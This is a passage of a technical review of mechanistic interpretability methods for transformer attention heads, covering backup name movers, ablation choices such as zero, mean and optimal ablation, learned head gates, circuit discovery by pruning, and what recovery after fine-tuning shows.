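Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers and examining the model again. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general procedure. The researcher supplies a set S of heads known to matter, here the three name movers. For every other head u, the procedure measures how much removing u changes the model's output, first with S in place and then with S removed. The heads whose effect grows most when S is removed are the likely backups.

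Let z(M) be the list of scores the model gives to every token in its vocabulary when the heads in M are missing, with z(∅) for the intact model. The score of head u is then

E[z(S) − z(S ∪ {u})] − E[z(∅) − z({u})]

E measures the size of a change v in the scores. It is the average over prompts of Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i and v̄ is the average of v weighted by these probabilities. A change that raises every token's score equally counts as zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The procedure takes about two runs over the prompts per head and requires no right answers or gradients.

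The invented model has a single output score, so E can be the square of the change in that score. When S is head A, head B scores 1.8² − 0 = 3.24 and head C scores 0, although removing either B or C alone from the intact model had no effect.

Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. In their construction, the model's scores are

base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w

where w is a fixed change in the scores, q is 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 once they are gone, and b is 1 while the backup is present and 0 once it is removed. Another head also has an activation of 1 but appears nowhere in the formula. While q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. The backup and the irrelevant head therefore have the same activation, the same derivative (zero) and the same effect when removed (none), and no score calculated from these three readings can tell them apart. When q = 0, the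 bracket equals b, and removing the backup wipes out w.

If S is a single head s, the growth in u's effect equals the joint effect of s and u minus their separate effects, which is the interaction defined earlier for pairs of heads. If S contains three heads, the growth is the sum of the seven interactions between u and one or more of those heads. The procedure measures this total without measuring each interaction separately.

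The test on GPT-2 small was to pick out the eight documented backup heads from 141 candidates. Gong and colleagues report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removal from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best of three gradient-based scores, intact model | 0.665 |
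| Effect of removal once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model with and without the name movers. Even the best gradient-based score rises to 0.938 when the researcher takes the difference between its values in the two states.

The researchers also checked whether any equally harmful removal would expose the same heads. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, size of the change in output, and depth in the model. With these sets in place of S, the AUC averaged 0.40, which is below chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model is damaged.

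Still, the gap between 0.941 and 0.665 overstates how hard the backups are to detect in the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers, with nothing removed, gives an AUC of 0.93. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only the three readings listed above and only a perfectly dormant backup, whereas the real ones already attend to the right name and write some of it. Even with an AUC of 0.941, only four of the procedure's first eight heads are documented backups, though some of the others may be helpers that Wang and colleagues' cut-off left out. Removing the procedure's top eight along with the name movers gave a logit difference that was on average 0.99 away from the result of removing the documented backups, not much closer than the 1.24 for random sets of eight.

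Outside the indirect-object task, nobody has a list of known backup heads to check against, so Gong and colleagues used indirect tests. In GPT-2 small, the score agreed with a direct measurement of each head's repair in 11 of 12 combinations of prompt type and removed heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. They also tested eight other models on completing repeated sequences. In every model, removing the main heads for this task along with ten heads picked by the procedure did more damage than removing the main heads along with ten random ones. A gradient-based score from the intact model did about as well on average. The procedure has so far shown a clear advantage only in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, and it works only if the researcher already knows some heads that matter.

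### Learned function or by-product

Researchers still dispute why models contain backups. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause is dropout, a training technique that sets random parts of a network's activations to zero at each step. A model trained this way has to work with parts missing, so it may have learned backups for them.

Self-repair does not require dropout. McDougall and colleagues note that the Pythia models were trained without it, and Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia models of several sizes. Copy suppression also appears in Pythia, in a weaker form. But the Pythia results include the effects of rescaling and suppression, and they don't show that Pythia has anything like GPT-2's backup name movers. Dropout could still have made those backups stronger. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without dropout, then remove the name movers from both.

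Rushing and Nanda lean towards seeing at least much of the repair as a by-product. The rescaling is arithmetic that would happen in any model with this kind of normalisation. They also point out that removing a head can put the model into an internal state that no real text produces, so the model need not have learned its response as a repair. Copy suppression fits this view too. Head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident on ordinary text, which is useful even when no head has been removed, and its part in the repair follows from that.

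They explain the backups with what they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer updates the residual stream, a draft of the answer, to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can move names, and the first to run does so and leaves a sign that the job is done. If that head is removed, the sign is missing and a later head moves the name instead. In support, they report that the backups move names on more general text even when no head has been removed. The backups also start moving names on the indirect-object task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. And some heads write less when the researchers add the head's own output to its input, as though the work were already done.

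The hypothesis doesn't cover every head. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that heads which copy from the previous token or continue repeated sequences don't seem to be repaired. Long chains of heads, like the one that steers the name movers away from "John", are also hard to repeat in later layers.

Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, and think redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study only a narrow slice of what a model does. This agrees with what Rushing and Nanda saw on general text. The backups look like ordinary name-moving heads that have little to do on this one task, rather than spares kept for emergencies. That would also explain why training kept them.

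## When removing a head does harm, has its function been found?

Self-repair can make a head look less important than it is, but the way researchers remove a head can make it look more important. The measured drop in performance comes partly from losing the information the head supplied and partly from giving later layers inputs unlike those they received in training.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a head's output can do harm. Deletion is the loss of the information in that output, and only this effect bears on what the head was doing. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value makes the model treat its input as a different one, or puts the later layers into a state that no training text produced.

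### One head, four replacements

Another invented model answers yes or no, and both answers are equally common. One head writes 6 when the right answer is yes and 4 when it is no. Later layers turn the head's output a into a lead for "yes" of 7 × (a − 5), subtracting 5 because the output was always around 5 during training. In the intact model the right answer leads by 7, which gives it a probability of 99.9%. The error is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right answer.

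| Value in place of the head's output | Average error |
|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.001 |
| 0 | 17.5 |
| The head's output on a randomly chosen prompt | 3.5 |
| The head's average output, 5 | 0.69 |
| The constant that gives the lowest error, also 5 | 0.69 |

None of these replacements carries any information about the prompt, so the best the model can do is give each answer 50%. Its error is then ln 2, or 0.69, which is the harm from deletion itself. With 0 in place of the head's output, the lead for "yes" is −35 and the model is all but certain of "no" on every prompt. Its error is 35 on half of the prompts and almost nothing on the rest, an average of about 17.5, so about 96% of the harm comes from the choice of 0. When the replacement is the head's output on a randomly chosen prompt, that prompt has the opposite answer half the time, and the model is then confidently wrong.

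Researchers call these methods zero, resample, mean and optimal ablation. Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's proposal. They replace the head's output with the constant

a* = argminₐ E[loss(model(x, a), model(x))]

where model(x) is the intact model's output on a text x, and model(x, a) is its output when the researcher fixes the head's output at a. No replacement that ignores the text can do less harm. A randomly drawn value is a lottery over constants, and the average result of a lottery can't beat its best ticket. To find the constant, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) uses the same recipe, with up to 1,000 steps and a check on separate data to decide when to stop.

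The mean is guaranteed to be the best constant replacement for a head's output if the model's output depends linearly on the head's output and the loss is squared distance. The later layers of real models are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice too.

Zero and mean ablation also measure different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), on heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over some reference texts and the variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If a head raises the score of every name on a task where the answer is always a name, mean ablation leaves this useful contribution in place, and optimal ablation can too, so both would understate what the head does. Zero ablation would include the contribution in the measured effect, along with any damage from the zeros themselves.

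### How far the choice changes measured importance

Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They ablated each of the model's 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on an edited copy of the prompt, here one with different names. The other words stay the same, so the replacement fits the rest of the run better. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the counterfactual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

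| Replacement | Average harm | Optimal harm as a share of this harm (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% | 0.59 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 18% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.91 |

For the median component, a different replacement can avoid about nine-tenths of the harm caused by zeroing its output, without giving the model any information about the prompt. The choice of replacement also changes which components look important, since the ranking from zero ablation agrees only loosely with the others. Counterfactual and optimal ablation nearly agree for the median component but differ about eightfold on average, so the disagreement must come from a few components with large effects.

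The effect of resample ablation depends on how varied the prompts are. The indirect-object prompts follow several templates, so the replacement value may come from a sentence with different words at nearly every position. On a task with a single template, most words match and the replacement does less damage.

Optimal ablation gives a lower bound on a head's importance, and the bound can be too low. The constant that replaces the head's output keeps whatever the head contributes equally to every prompt, and the search could also find a constant that activates backup heads.

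In other experiments, the choice between zeros and means hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K school maths problems. Zeroing them lowered the score by 40.6%, and replacing their outputs with means lowered it by 36.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of questions. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. The large drop therefore depends on which heads are removed, and hardly on whether zeros or means replace their outputs. It may still include spoofing, because the mean is not the least harmful constant.

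Even a value from real text can produce an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the circle's edge, gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the natural states. A researcher who combines one head's output on one text with the other heads' outputs on another makes the same kind of mixture. Grant and colleagues note that this is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate routes through the network that natural text never uses.

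Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) looked for such routes in four language models by editing the residual stream to change the model's answer. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the edits that produced the expected answer relied on neurons working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% for one kind of edit. The check can miss cases where each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is abnormal. Because these edits targeted an answer instead of removing a head, the low rates are only indirect reassurance about ablation.

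### How much a change of scale restores

If part of a drop is mismatch, a crude adjustment that teaches the model nothing should recover it. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, made such an adjustment in the top eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They deleted the matrices that compute the attention weights and kept W_V and W_O, so each position now reads only its own vector:

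xᵢ ← xᵢ + α xᵢ W_V W_O

With α = 1, this leftover output enters the residual stream at full strength. Liu and Liu then searched for a better α in each layer, from the top down, without training any weights. They tried values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one that gave the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Average accuracy | Full model | Pruned, α = 1 | Pruned, α searched | Share of drop restored |
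|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks with given answer options | 65.6% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 69% |
| Five tasks with written answers | 43.1% | 3.4% | 31.1% | 70% |

Eight numbers recovered about 70% of the lost performance on both kinds of task. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 49.7% to 1.3% after the cut, and the search brought it back to 36.2%. A researcher who saw only the 1.3% might conclude that the model solves these problems almost entirely with attention in the top layers.

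The best values of α show where the mismatch came from. Three of the eight are 0, four are 0.1 or 0.2, and only the top layer's is high, at 0.8. The search mostly reduced or removed the output left after pruning. In the full model, a head averages over many positions, or attends to the sink token and writes almost nothing. After pruning, each head reads its own position in full, which probably makes its output far too large.

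The 70% is therefore specific to this way of pruning and doesn't carry over to zeroing a head, which leaves nothing to scale. Liu and Liu compare the searched values only with α = 1, so it is unclear how much better they are than α = 0 in all eight layers. The 12 points still missing on written answers are better evidence of lost function, since these layers can no longer bring in information from other positions. Some of that loss may still be mismatch, because one number per layer, chosen on Wikipedia text, is a coarse correction. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the searched values lowered accuracy to 75.0%, from 82.1% with α = 1, which matched the full model.

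Neuroscientists have run into a similar problem. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced the motor cortex of rats and a song-related area of zebra finches called Nif. The rats' learned movements and the birds' songs broke down, although both skills recover by themselves after permanent lesions of the same areas. In the finches, silencing Nif disturbed the activity of HVC, a downstream area that controls song, and this disturbance faded within days of a lesion. Ablating a head resembles the sudden silencing, since in both cases a downstream part loses an input it is tuned to and fails at a task it could otherwise do. But HVC seems to readjust its own activity over days, whereas a transformer with fixed weights does not recover. Further training changes the weights by correcting errors on examples, and it can build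 a new solution. A model's recovery through training is therefore weaker evidence than an animal's spontaneous recovery that the skill never needed the missing part.

### Gains after removal

Removing a head sometimes improves a model, as Michel and colleagues found in a few cases. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) zeroed heads one at a time in four layers of four models and tested each pruned model on 500 math problems. Many removals left accuracy unchanged or raised it. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing one head in layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that some heads contribute redundant or even harmful information.

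However, they chose the best head for each subject and layer on the same problems they used to report its gain. With enough heads to choose from, some will look harmful by luck. Suppose a subject has 40 problems, and removing any head changes the result on eight of them, each equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. No head is harmful, but removing a given head still has a 3.5% chance of producing a gain of at least six problems, or 15 points. If the heads' results are independent, the chance of seeing such a gain for at least one of 48 heads is about 82%. To avoid this, a researcher can choose the head on half of the problems and measure its gain on the other half.

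Nguyen and colleagues also trained a system to pick which heads to remove for each new problem, and this solved more problems than sampling answers from the full model did. That is better evidence that the removals are useful, but it doesn't settle whether the heads do harm. Their measure counts a problem as solved if any of N answers is right, which rewards variety. The pruned models also gave their most likely answers, while the full model's answers were random samples, so the comparison leaves out the full model's most likely answer.

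If the gain holds up on new problems, zeros work better on those problems than the head's output. The head could still be useful elsewhere. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, for example, lowers the right name's score on the indirect-object task but improves predictions on ordinary text. Even on the same text, a gain doesn't necessarily mean that the head was lowering the correct answer's score. Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and found that the correct token's score could rise even where the head had been adding to it. The rise came from the rescaling, the only step after that head.

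At the opposite extreme, the same study by Nguyen and colleagues found that removing head 3 of the first layer drove accuracy to near zero in several models. They did not investigate why, and the collapse alone doesn't show that the head is specialized for mathematics. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so removing the head may have left the model unable to do any task.

### Depending on a head and knowing what it computes

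Harm from removing a head supports the claim that the output depends on the head, meaning that the output changes when a researcher replaces the head's output with a stated value. It does not support the much stronger claim that the head computes X, which specifies what the head reads, what it writes, and that this is how the model does X.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested how much more a researcher can learn from removing heads. Huang gave GPT-2 small four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads, chose the five whose removal did the most harm on 100 prompts, and measured the effect of removing them on 100 others. On average, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads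 and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets matched the chosen five, so the effect is real and larger than removing an arbitrary head would cause.

Huang then checked whether the effect was specific to copying by removing the same heads while the model did simple addition. The harm on copying exceeded the harm on addition by only 0.139, so removing the heads did about two-thirds as much harm on addition. Random sets of heads produced a difference at least as large 7.8% of the time, and 27.4% when Huang repeated the test with 500 prompts. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the difference was clear (p = 0.001). Addition is a weak comparison for GPT-2 small, which got none of the sums right even when intact. A task that the model does well and that needs no copying would be a better comparison.

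The positions of the five heads are another reason for caution. Models usually continue a repeated sequence with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to mark which word came before each word. Three of Huang's five heads are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, however much harm their removal does. Huang does not claim that the five heads do the copying.

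Controls should match the removed heads in whatever else could cause harm. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning models, tested heads that were mostly in late layers, so its control removed the same number of other heads from each of those layers. A stricter control would also match the size of the heads' outputs, because zeroing a head with large outputs disturbs later layers more, whatever the head computes.

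A control can also show that researchers have credited the wrong heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*) studied how models pick up a task from ten examples in the prompt. Earlier work had credited induction heads, and removing them lowers accuracy. But many induction heads also score high as function vector heads, which write a summary of the task that later layers can use. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious harm.

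The result also depended on the measure. Earlier studies had measured how much lower a model's error is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. On this measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, although the gap shrank as models grew. Both measures are called "in-context learning", so a finding can hold for the measure a study used without holding for the ability its readers have in mind.

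To support the claim that a head computes X, researchers also need to test the head's output directly. Yin and Steinhardt identified function vector heads by taking each head's average output on prompts with correct examples and inserting it into prompts with shuffled example answers. If the right answer then became more likely, the head's output must have carried something about the task. The evidence for the name movers in GPT-2 small also comes from tests of what they attend to and write, since removing all three hardly changed the answer.

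## What does a learned selection of heads show if the weights stay fixed?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose which heads to remove, either one at a time or in order of a score. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* instead uses an optimiser to choose them, training one gate per head to minimise L(θ, m) while the weights θ stay frozen. Voita and colleagues trained the gates and weights together.

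### How the gates learn

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, ways to choose which heads to keep, too many to test one by one. Gradient descent can search among them only if the objective changes smoothly, but the number of heads kept changes in whole steps.

The usual way round this is to make the gates random. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used such gates on BERT's neurons, and they work the same way on heads. Each head h has one trainable number φₕ. At every training step the computer draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each head and calculates

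sₕ = σ((log(U/(1 − U)) + φₕ) / β)

mₕ = min(1, max(0, 1.2 sₕ − 0.1))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, often 0.66. The second line stretches the range to between −0.1 and 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so the gate is often exactly 0 (shut) or 1 (fully open). The gate's value follows the Hard Concrete distribution. With φₕ = 0, the gate is shut 17% of the time, fully open 17% of the time and in between otherwise. With φₕ = 4, it is fully open 92% of the time and almost never shut.

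The probability that a gate is not shut is σ(φₕ + β log 11), which changes smoothly with φₕ. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of open gates, and the search minimises

E[L(θ, m)] + λ Σₕ σ(φₕ + β log 11)

The first term is the task error, averaged over the random draws. The second adds λ for each open gate, so a head tends to be kept only if closing its gate, with the other gates unchanged, would raise the error by more than about λ. Cao and colleagues kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training and then raised it gradually. At the end, the researcher fixes each gate at 0 or 1. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses this objective, with a gate on every weight.

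### Sorting heads into helpful, harmful and irrelevant

A gate may end up near 1 because the task needs the head, or because the gate's value makes no difference and so the fitting never moved it. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) gives each head one gate, an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and fits the gates three times to tell these cases apart. The first fit minimises only the task error. The other two start from that result, one adding a slight push towards 1 to give the gates G⁺ and the other a slight push towards 0 to give G⁻.

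A head is helpful if its gate stays open under pressure to shut, and its score for helping is G⁻. A head is harmful if its gate stays shut under pressure to open, and its score for harming is 1 − G⁺. A head is irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure both ways, and its score for irrelevance is G⁺ × (1 − G⁻). For example, a head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.10 scores 0.10 for helping, 0.05 for harming and 0.86 for irrelevance.

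Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, on syntax, common-sense and mathematics problems. On syntax and common sense, nearly two-thirds of the heads scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance. On mathematics, 39.0% did, and 52.6% scored at least 0.5 for helping. In the gated model, switching off helpful heads one after another made the right answer less likely, switching off harmful ones made it more likely, and switching off irrelevant ones hardly changed it. This confirms the labels only in the setting that produced them, because the rest of the model still ran with the fitted gates G⁺.

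The labels depended heavily on the run. Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with 10 random seeds, and the table shows the percentage of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that scored at least 0.5.

| Task | Helpful in all runs | Helpful in at least one | Harmful in all runs | Harmful in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
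| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

On syntax, the two "at least one" figures add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of the heads received both labels. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several selections of heads that can do a task and that overlap little, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Some of the variation may instead be noise in the search. Either way, a label from a single run describes the head's part in one selection, not a fixed property of the head.

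Nam and colleagues also used gates to separate two abilities, working out a task from examples in the prompt and working it out from a written instruction. They trained one set of gates on five word tasks to keep the first ability and destroy the second, then tested on a sixth task, turning singular words into plurals. Accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. The separation was poorer in the opposite direction, where gates trained to keep instructions and destroy learning from examples cut accuracy with instructions to 21%. Since the sixth task wasn't used in training, the gates must have found something more general than the five tasks, but the two abilities seem to share some heads.

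### Finding a circuit by pruning

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, use Hard Concrete gates to look for circuits. They put gates on heads, feed-forward blocks and individual neurons at once, 55,465 of them in GPT-2 small. A shut gate applies counterfactual ablation, here with an altered prompt that calls for a different answer:

output = m × (output on the real prompt) + (1 − m) × (output on the altered prompt)

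In one task, the real prompt describes a war that started in 1950 and ended in "19", and the model should continue with a number above 50. The altered prompt changes the start year to 1901, so the parts outside the circuit carry misleading information, and the parts inside must produce the right answer despite it. The objective rewards matching the full model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, preferring the right answer by some margin, and closing gates.

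For indirect object identification, the search kept 34 of the 144 heads and half of the feed-forward blocks, and the pruned model scored the right name higher on 95.8% of the test prompts. The search kept 32 heads for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name (98.4%) and only 9 for the war task (99.2%). In Llama-3.2-1B, 58 of 512 heads were enough for indirect object identification.

Results like these support the claim that the selected parts are sufficient to do the task on prompts like those in the test, given these weights and this replacement for everything else. Retraining plays no part in the result. When the gates stay between 0 and 1, as in causal head gating, the claim covers rescaled heads instead of the original ones.

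### Masks that create a solution

People usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that the selected heads are how the full model does the task. The main objection is that choosing which heads to remove is itself a kind of learning, so a good enough search might build a solution from heads that were doing something else, or nothing in particular, in the full model.

Selecting which weights to keep can produce an accurate network even when the weights are random. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) left the random weights of image classifiers fixed, trained a score for each weight, and kept the top-scoring share in every layer. Inside a random Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that was as accurate as a trained ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, and had fewer weights.

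They explain this by counting subnetworks. If each of S subnetworks works with probability q, the chance that none works is (1 − q)^S. A network with 1,000 weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, subnetworks, so even if q is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance that none works is practically zero. The formula assumes that subnetworks are independent, but they share weights, so the argument is more an intuition than a proof.

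Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, reused one layer of random weights throughout a translation model, with a different mask each time to select which weights were used. The best selection scored 29.45 BLEU on a German–English test, against 34.66 for a trained transformer. On a larger English–German test it scored 17.29, against 27.51. A reader who saw only the 29.45 could easily mistake it for evidence of what training had put in the weights, although these weights were never trained.

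Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that pruning without retraining can in principle work well. Their Theorem 3 compares any transformer T, with L layers and weight matrices of norm at most 1, to a wider random transformer with 4L layers and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, some of the random weights can be set to zero so that the network's output differs from T's by at most ε times the size of the input, for all inputs of a fixed length and bounded size.

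The proof builds on an earlier result for simpler networks. To illustrate that result with a single weight, suppose T has a weight of 0.5 and the random network offers five parallel paths with strengths 0.62, −0.35, 0.81, −0.17 and 0.23. Keeping the first, second and fifth gives 0.62 − 0.35 + 0.23 = 0.5. Each additional path doubles the number of possible sums, so the distance from the target weight to the nearest sum shrinks roughly by half. Matching a weight to within ε therefore takes only about log(1/ε) paths, so the width the theorem requires grows with log(1/ε).

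Wen and colleagues apply this construction layer by layer. They prune two random layers to imitate each layer of T, which uses 2L of the 4L layers, and prune the rest to pass their input on almost unchanged. These pass-through layers can sit at any depth, so the same pruned weight matrix can appear in two networks that compute different things. For this reason, Wen and colleagues warn against interpreting any matrix on its own.

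The theorem does not transfer directly to heads. It concerns pruning single weights, whereas a head's gate keeps or removes thousands of weights together, so the gate can't select a subset of them with a useful sum. The theorem also proves only that a suitable pruning exists, not that gradient descent would find it. The experiments with random networks partly address that second limitation, but they also masked single weights.

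The number of gates is a rough guide to how seriously to take the objection. Cao and colleagues measure the complexity of a search in bits, one for each on-or-off gate. Choosing among GPT-2 small's heads takes 144 bits, while masking every weight would take over 100 million. Haider and colleagues trained gates amounting to 55,465 bits on only 200 sentences for indirect object identification. They tested on 1,000 other sentences, which rules out memorisation, but the training could still have produced a new solution that works for that type of sentence.

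### Testing whether the search found or built the solution

Cao and colleagues ran the same search on a BERT model with random weights. If the search scores nearly as well there, the trained model's score is weak evidence of what that model learned in training. They tested one version that kept the trained word vectors and one in which everything was random, on three language tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding the grammatical links between words (dependency parsing), and finding names. The last column shows the results of training all the weights of a fully random model instead of only the masks. Scores are out of 100.

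| Task | Trained BERT, masks only | Random layers, trained word vectors, masks only | All random, masks only | All random, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 | 84.4 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 | 74.5 |
| Names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 70.1 |

On dependency parsing, the trained layers score 32.6 points higher than random ones, which is good evidence that the search found something the layers learned in training. On parts of speech, the difference is only 5.9 points. A search on trained BERT alone would have given a high score of 93.4 without showing how much of it came from the layers. The random models' scores also partly reflect a small classifier that Cao and colleagues trained on top of each model. The last column shows that training all the weights can build much more than masking can, so the objection applies even more strongly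 to pruning with retraining.

The surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers in the random model but concentrated in the trained one, where those for parts of speech were in the lowest layers, followed by those for grammatical links and then those for names. The same control would work for heads, but Nam and colleagues did not run their method on a random network.

Another check is to repeat the search from different starting points, as Haider and colleagues did five times for indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B. The selected heads were highly consistent, unlike those from the ten runs of causal head gating. Haider and colleagues' objective also includes matching the full model's predictions, which leaves fewer acceptable solutions, but the studies differ in too many ways to say whether this explains the greater consistency. Agreement between runs shows that the choice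 was not arbitrary, but the full model may still work differently, since a search could build the same new solution every time.

The selected heads need to be compared inside the full model and inside the pruned one. Suppose a search kept GPT-2 small's backup name movers and dropped the three name movers. The pruned model would still do the task, but only because the backups write about three times as much as they do in the intact model. This change would be visible in the backups' output but not in the accuracy.

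A selection can also be accurate on a task and still be a poor model of the full network. Haider and colleagues compared their method with DiscoGP, which also learns masks but puts zeros in place of what it removes. On indirect object identification, DiscoGP's selection was 93.1% accurate at ranking the right name above the wrong one, close to their own 95.8%. But its predictions over the whole vocabulary were much further from those of the full GPT-2, with a divergence of 6.69 against 0.47, where 0 means identical. Haider and colleagues warn that pruning with zeros or averages "might simply learn a new solution", and they use altered prompts to make this less likely.

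They also examined what the surviving heads in Llama-3.2-1B attend to and write. Several in the last two layers attend to the right name and raise its score, like GPT-2's name movers. This makes it less plausible that selecting heads created a new solution, but GPT-2 is a different model. The evidence would be stronger if the same heads did the same thing in the unpruned Llama.

### Excluded heads are not idle

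Even a selection that passes every check leaves the excluded heads unexplained. In the invented model, change B's factor from 0.9 to 1, so that B writes 2 minus whatever A wrote. With gates on both heads the score is

2m_A + 2m_B(1 − m_A) = 2(m_A + m_B − m_A m_B)

Swapping A and B leaves this unchanged. Either head alone gives the full score of 2, so the penalty on open gates leaves only one of them open, and which one is random. If the search keeps B, it excludes A, which supplies the entire score in the full model.

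In GPT-2 small, for example, Haider and colleagues' selection for indirect object identification contains no heads from layers 8 and 11. It therefore leaves out some of the heads that steer the name movers, as well as head 11.10, which suppresses the right name, although all of these have measurable effects in the full model. The selection can do without them, and dropping 11.10 may even help, because the objective rewards a clear lead for the right name.

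The size of the selection also depends on λ. A higher penalty per gate removes heads whose contribution is real but small. Haider and colleagues chose λ for each task and model after a few trial runs. A claim that a task "uses 34 heads" should therefore include the λ and the resulting accuracy. Testing whether the task also needs those 34 would require removing them and evaluating the model with the other 110.

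## What does recovery after fine-tuning show?

Fine-tuning can change the remaining heads, while a search over gates can only combine heads as they are. When a pruned model recovers, training from those weights, on that data and for that many steps, has reached a good solution without the removed heads. Those heads may still have contributed to the score before pruning. In the invented model, heads A and B supplied the whole score of 2, and training head C after removing them still brought the score back to 1.9.

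Wen and colleagues distinguish a head's importance when all other heads stay fixed from its importance when the others can adapt to its absence. Recovery after fine-tuning is evidence only about the second kind of importance.

Recovery depends on the starting weights, the data, the number of training steps and the task. *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020) reports that removing heads before training begins reduces translation quality, but that removing up to three-quarters of them early in training lowered BLEU by only 0.1 on average for Turkish–English. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* that multilingual BERT had almost the same relative losses as ordinary BERT on four English tasks, but larger losses on a test of transfer between languages.

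### Good, random and bad parts of BERT

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky compared how well different parts of one model recover. They fine-tuned BERT on the nine tasks of GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tests, with five random seeds per task. They scored each head with the gradient measure of Michel and colleagues and each feed-forward block with an equivalent one. At each step they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and one block, as long as the model kept at least 90% of the unpruned model's score. Then they continued removing heads alone and blocks alone.

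The subnetwork left after pruning is called "good". A random subnetwork is the same size, but its parts are drawn at random from the whole model. A "bad" subnetwork contains the parts that pruning discarded, plus enough randomly chosen parts of the good subnetwork to reach the same size.

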